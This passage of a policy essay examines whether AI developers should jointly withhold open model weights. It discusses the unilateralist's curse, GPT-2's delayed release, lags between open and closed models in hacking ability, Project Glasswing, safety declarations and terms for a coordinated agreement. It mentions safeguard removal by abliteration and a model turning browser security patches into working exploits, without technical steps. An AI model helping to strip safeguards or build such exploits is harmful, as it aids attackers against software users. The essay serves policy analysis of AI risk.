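Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone. One way to apply it is to require a majority vote. If the ten developers published only when at least six were in favour, the harmful release in the example would happen about once in 7,000 cases. The vote would also approve almost every release that was as beneficial as this one was harmful. If every developer had a veto, 65% of those beneficial releases would be blocked because at least one developer would wrongly object.

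In the model, developers care only about the common good. In practice, some also have a commercial reason to publish, so the problem may be worse. The problem was less severe for police facial recognition, because the vendor most willing to sell could supply only its own customers, and each of them still had to decide to buy.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, disputes the principle of conformity and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that history does not clearly support it. People who act without general approval are sometimes right. The curse applies to model weights only if publishing them would do more harm than good.

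### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Other people soon learned to build GPT-2. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his own version, but changed his mind after discussing it with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it in August. They argued that since others could do the same, publishing would help researchers defend against machine-written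 text.

Leahy was persuaded to hold back, but the full-size model stayed private for only about two more months. Gokaslan and Cohen's argument also shows why restraint may not last. In 2020, each company that stopped selling to police left the remaining sellers more exposed to criticism. But a developer who expects someone else to publish model weights has a reason to publish first, and once one developer has published, the others prevent little by holding back.

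OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need a delay. The case shows that a well-known company could delay a release by some months even when outsiders could copy its work cheaply, but it doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm. Copying a frontier model now costs far more than $50,000, which rules out most students but not well-funded rivals.

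### How much time withholding buys

Withholding weights can be useful even if someone eventually publishes a comparable model. Security teams, for example, can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in computer networks before attackers can download an equally capable one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time available by comparing scores on an index of AI progress. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown because no better open-weight model had appeared.

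The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after that analysis. In December the British institute AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model did about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had come out in June.

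| Ability | Open-weight model | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release dates | AISI |

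These estimates use different tests, so the differences between them may not be real, and their order can even reverse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by a US government testing centre, likened GLM-5.2's overall abilities to those of a closed model from about six months earlier, but its hacking abilities to those of one from about four months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* estimated lags of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, which may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

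The lag also leaves out unreleased models. Raschka warned that developers might have reached the same scores earlier in private. That would give outside defenders more time only if the developers let them use those models.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to the public about five months after the announcement. That number overstates how much safer the software became, because finding a vulnerability does not repair it. But a few months was evidently long enough for defenders to do a lot of useful work.

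A pact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would add little to this, because all three already withhold the weights of their most capable models. The lag depends more on companies such as Moonshot. If Moonshot alone had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private, the general lag on 3 December would have been at most 177 days, Ergo's figure. That would have lengthened the lag by at most 84 days, and by less if another Chinese model ranked between the two.

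### The case for publishing

Open-weight models have benefits that withholding would delay or prevent. AISI notes that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Lower prices are another benefit, though they help attackers too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

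Z.ai made a similar argument about security when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, rather than leave control to a few companies with closed models. This is a reasonable objection to Project Glasswing, because a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need such a model as much as a large company does but is less likely to be given access.

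Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after Z.ai published that model's weights, there was little public evidence of greater harm. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He also doubted whether "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of repairs.

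He pointed out that an attacker needs more than a working exploit. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, but the experiment is good evidence that open-weight models make one difficult step cheap. It also makes the lack of evidence of widespread harm in the first month less reassuring.

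Whether to withhold a model's weights depends on what the model can do. The benefits of publishing easily outweigh the harm for a model that writes poems or summarises contracts, but a few months of lower prices would not justify releasing one that could help someone cause a pandemic. Models that can hack are harder to judge because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and the balance depends on how quickly people install security patches.

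In the ten-developer example, one developer's restraint makes a difference only if the other nine also hold back, which has a 39% chance. Otherwise, the public gets both the benefits and the harms from another developer's model. The likelihood that others will publish therefore reduces the expected effect of restraint on the public, but restraint is still the better choice if publishing does more harm than good. The developer gives up the commercial advantages of publishing whether or not its rivals hold back, which is a good reason to ask them for assurances.

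### What developers do now

Anthropic limits its models' most dangerous capabilities to certain customers. In November 2026 it released one model under two names (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. The June versions worked in much the same way, but at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI also requires organisations to register for its models that are best at attacking software.

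These restrictions resemble Microsoft's approval process for facial recognition. The company knows who its customers are and can reconsider whether to serve them. It can loosen the rules gradually, as Anthropic did between June and November, and tighten them again if something goes wrong.

In August 2026, Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get controlled access in the meantime. The delay shows that a company committed to publishing will sometimes wait. But strengthening safeguards helps little if users can remove them after the release, and two weeks gave defenders hardly any time to repair their software.

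At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a joint declaration, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company set its own thresholds, so Z.ai did not necessarily break its promise by publishing GLM-5.3. Microsoft's moratorium had the same weakness, because the company could decide for itself when a law was "grounded in human rights".

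In the most recent declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, developers do not promise to withhold any weights. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges both the danger of people removing safeguards, including by abliteration, and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", which excludes models whose weights have been published. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

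The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six states and ten companies, and says others may join. Neither list includes Moonshot, Z.ai or Amazon, which made the open-weight models with the shortest lags.

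Alaga and Schuett made a more demanding proposal in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

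"Coordinated Pausing" describes four ways AI developers could pause together. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, or all use the same auditor and pause if any member's model failed its tests. The law could also require tests and pauses. The 2020 moratoria most resembled the voluntary version, since public pressure was strong and there is no evidence that the companies had an agreement.

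An agreement that covered only the publication of weights would restrict developers much less than a pause in research, because they could keep training models and selling access to them. Companies that rely on subscriptions would therefore give up less by joining than companies that rely on other people to run their models.

### Terms for an agreement

An agreement to withhold model weights would need to include companies that would otherwise release them. Microsoft's moratorium had little immediate effect because it was not selling facial recognition to police, and NEC and Clearview AI continued to do so. For model weights, the companies equivalent to NEC and Clearview AI would be Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon. The agreement could be set to take effect only after an agreed list of these companies had signed, so that none would give up an advantage while the others kept theirs.

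Getting developers such as Moonshot to sign an agreement to withhold weights would be hard. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it did not have enough computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model and help Moonshot compete with American developers. Moonshot might want computing capacity or money in return for withholding the weights. An appeal to its reputation would probably work no better than it did on vendors that depended on police contracts.

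The capability threshold should be a test result that someone other than the developer measures. Amazon only recommended a match threshold to police, and Washington County did not use one. For hacking, the agreement could specify how far a model may get in a simulated attack. One of AISI's simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers should remove the safeguards first and try further training, since users will be able to do both if the weights are released.

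A fixed threshold could become pointless if a non-member publishes a model above it, because members would then be withholding something anyone could already download. Members could instead compare each new model with the best published weights and withhold it only if it is substantially more dangerous. But then every release by a non-member would allow members to publish more dangerous models too, so this rule would work only if few capable developers stayed outside the agreement.

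The agreement's scope needs precise wording because companies will decide for themselves what any ambiguous term means, as IBM did with "general purpose" and Amazon did when it narrowed its moratorium to "criminal investigations". The agreement should cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of a model, and smaller models trained on its output, if they exceed the threshold. It should also specify whether a developer may give the weights to a hosting company or a government, since either could leak them. Paid access and supervised research could continue.

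The date Amazon set for ending its moratorium arrived before Congress had acted, and the law Microsoft made its condition for resuming sales still does not exist. An agreement on weights could combine a condition with regular review dates. Members would withhold a model's weights until testers found that publishing them would add little danger, and would review the decision in public every six months so that harm from an unnecessary delay would not grow unnoticed. If they could not agree at a review, they should keep withholding, because they can't undo a harmful release the way they can end an unnecessary delay.

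Monitoring has to begin before publication. Nobody outside the three companies could inspect their customer lists in 2020, but each member of this agreement could give its model to an outside evaluator at least 60 days before publishing the weights. That is over four times the notice Z.ai gave, and would leave the evaluator time to test the model and tell the other members the result.

The evaluator should also inspect how members protect their weights, since a thief could publish them too. If each of ten developers had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%, even if every developer kept its promise.

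Rivals who agreed on such terms among themselves could violate antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett considered one of the main obstacles to their scheme. A government could reduce that risk by imposing the terms by law, which would also bind developers that refused to sign. But an American law would have limited force against Moonshot or Z.ai, the companies whose restraint would gain the most time, so they would also need a reason within China to comply.
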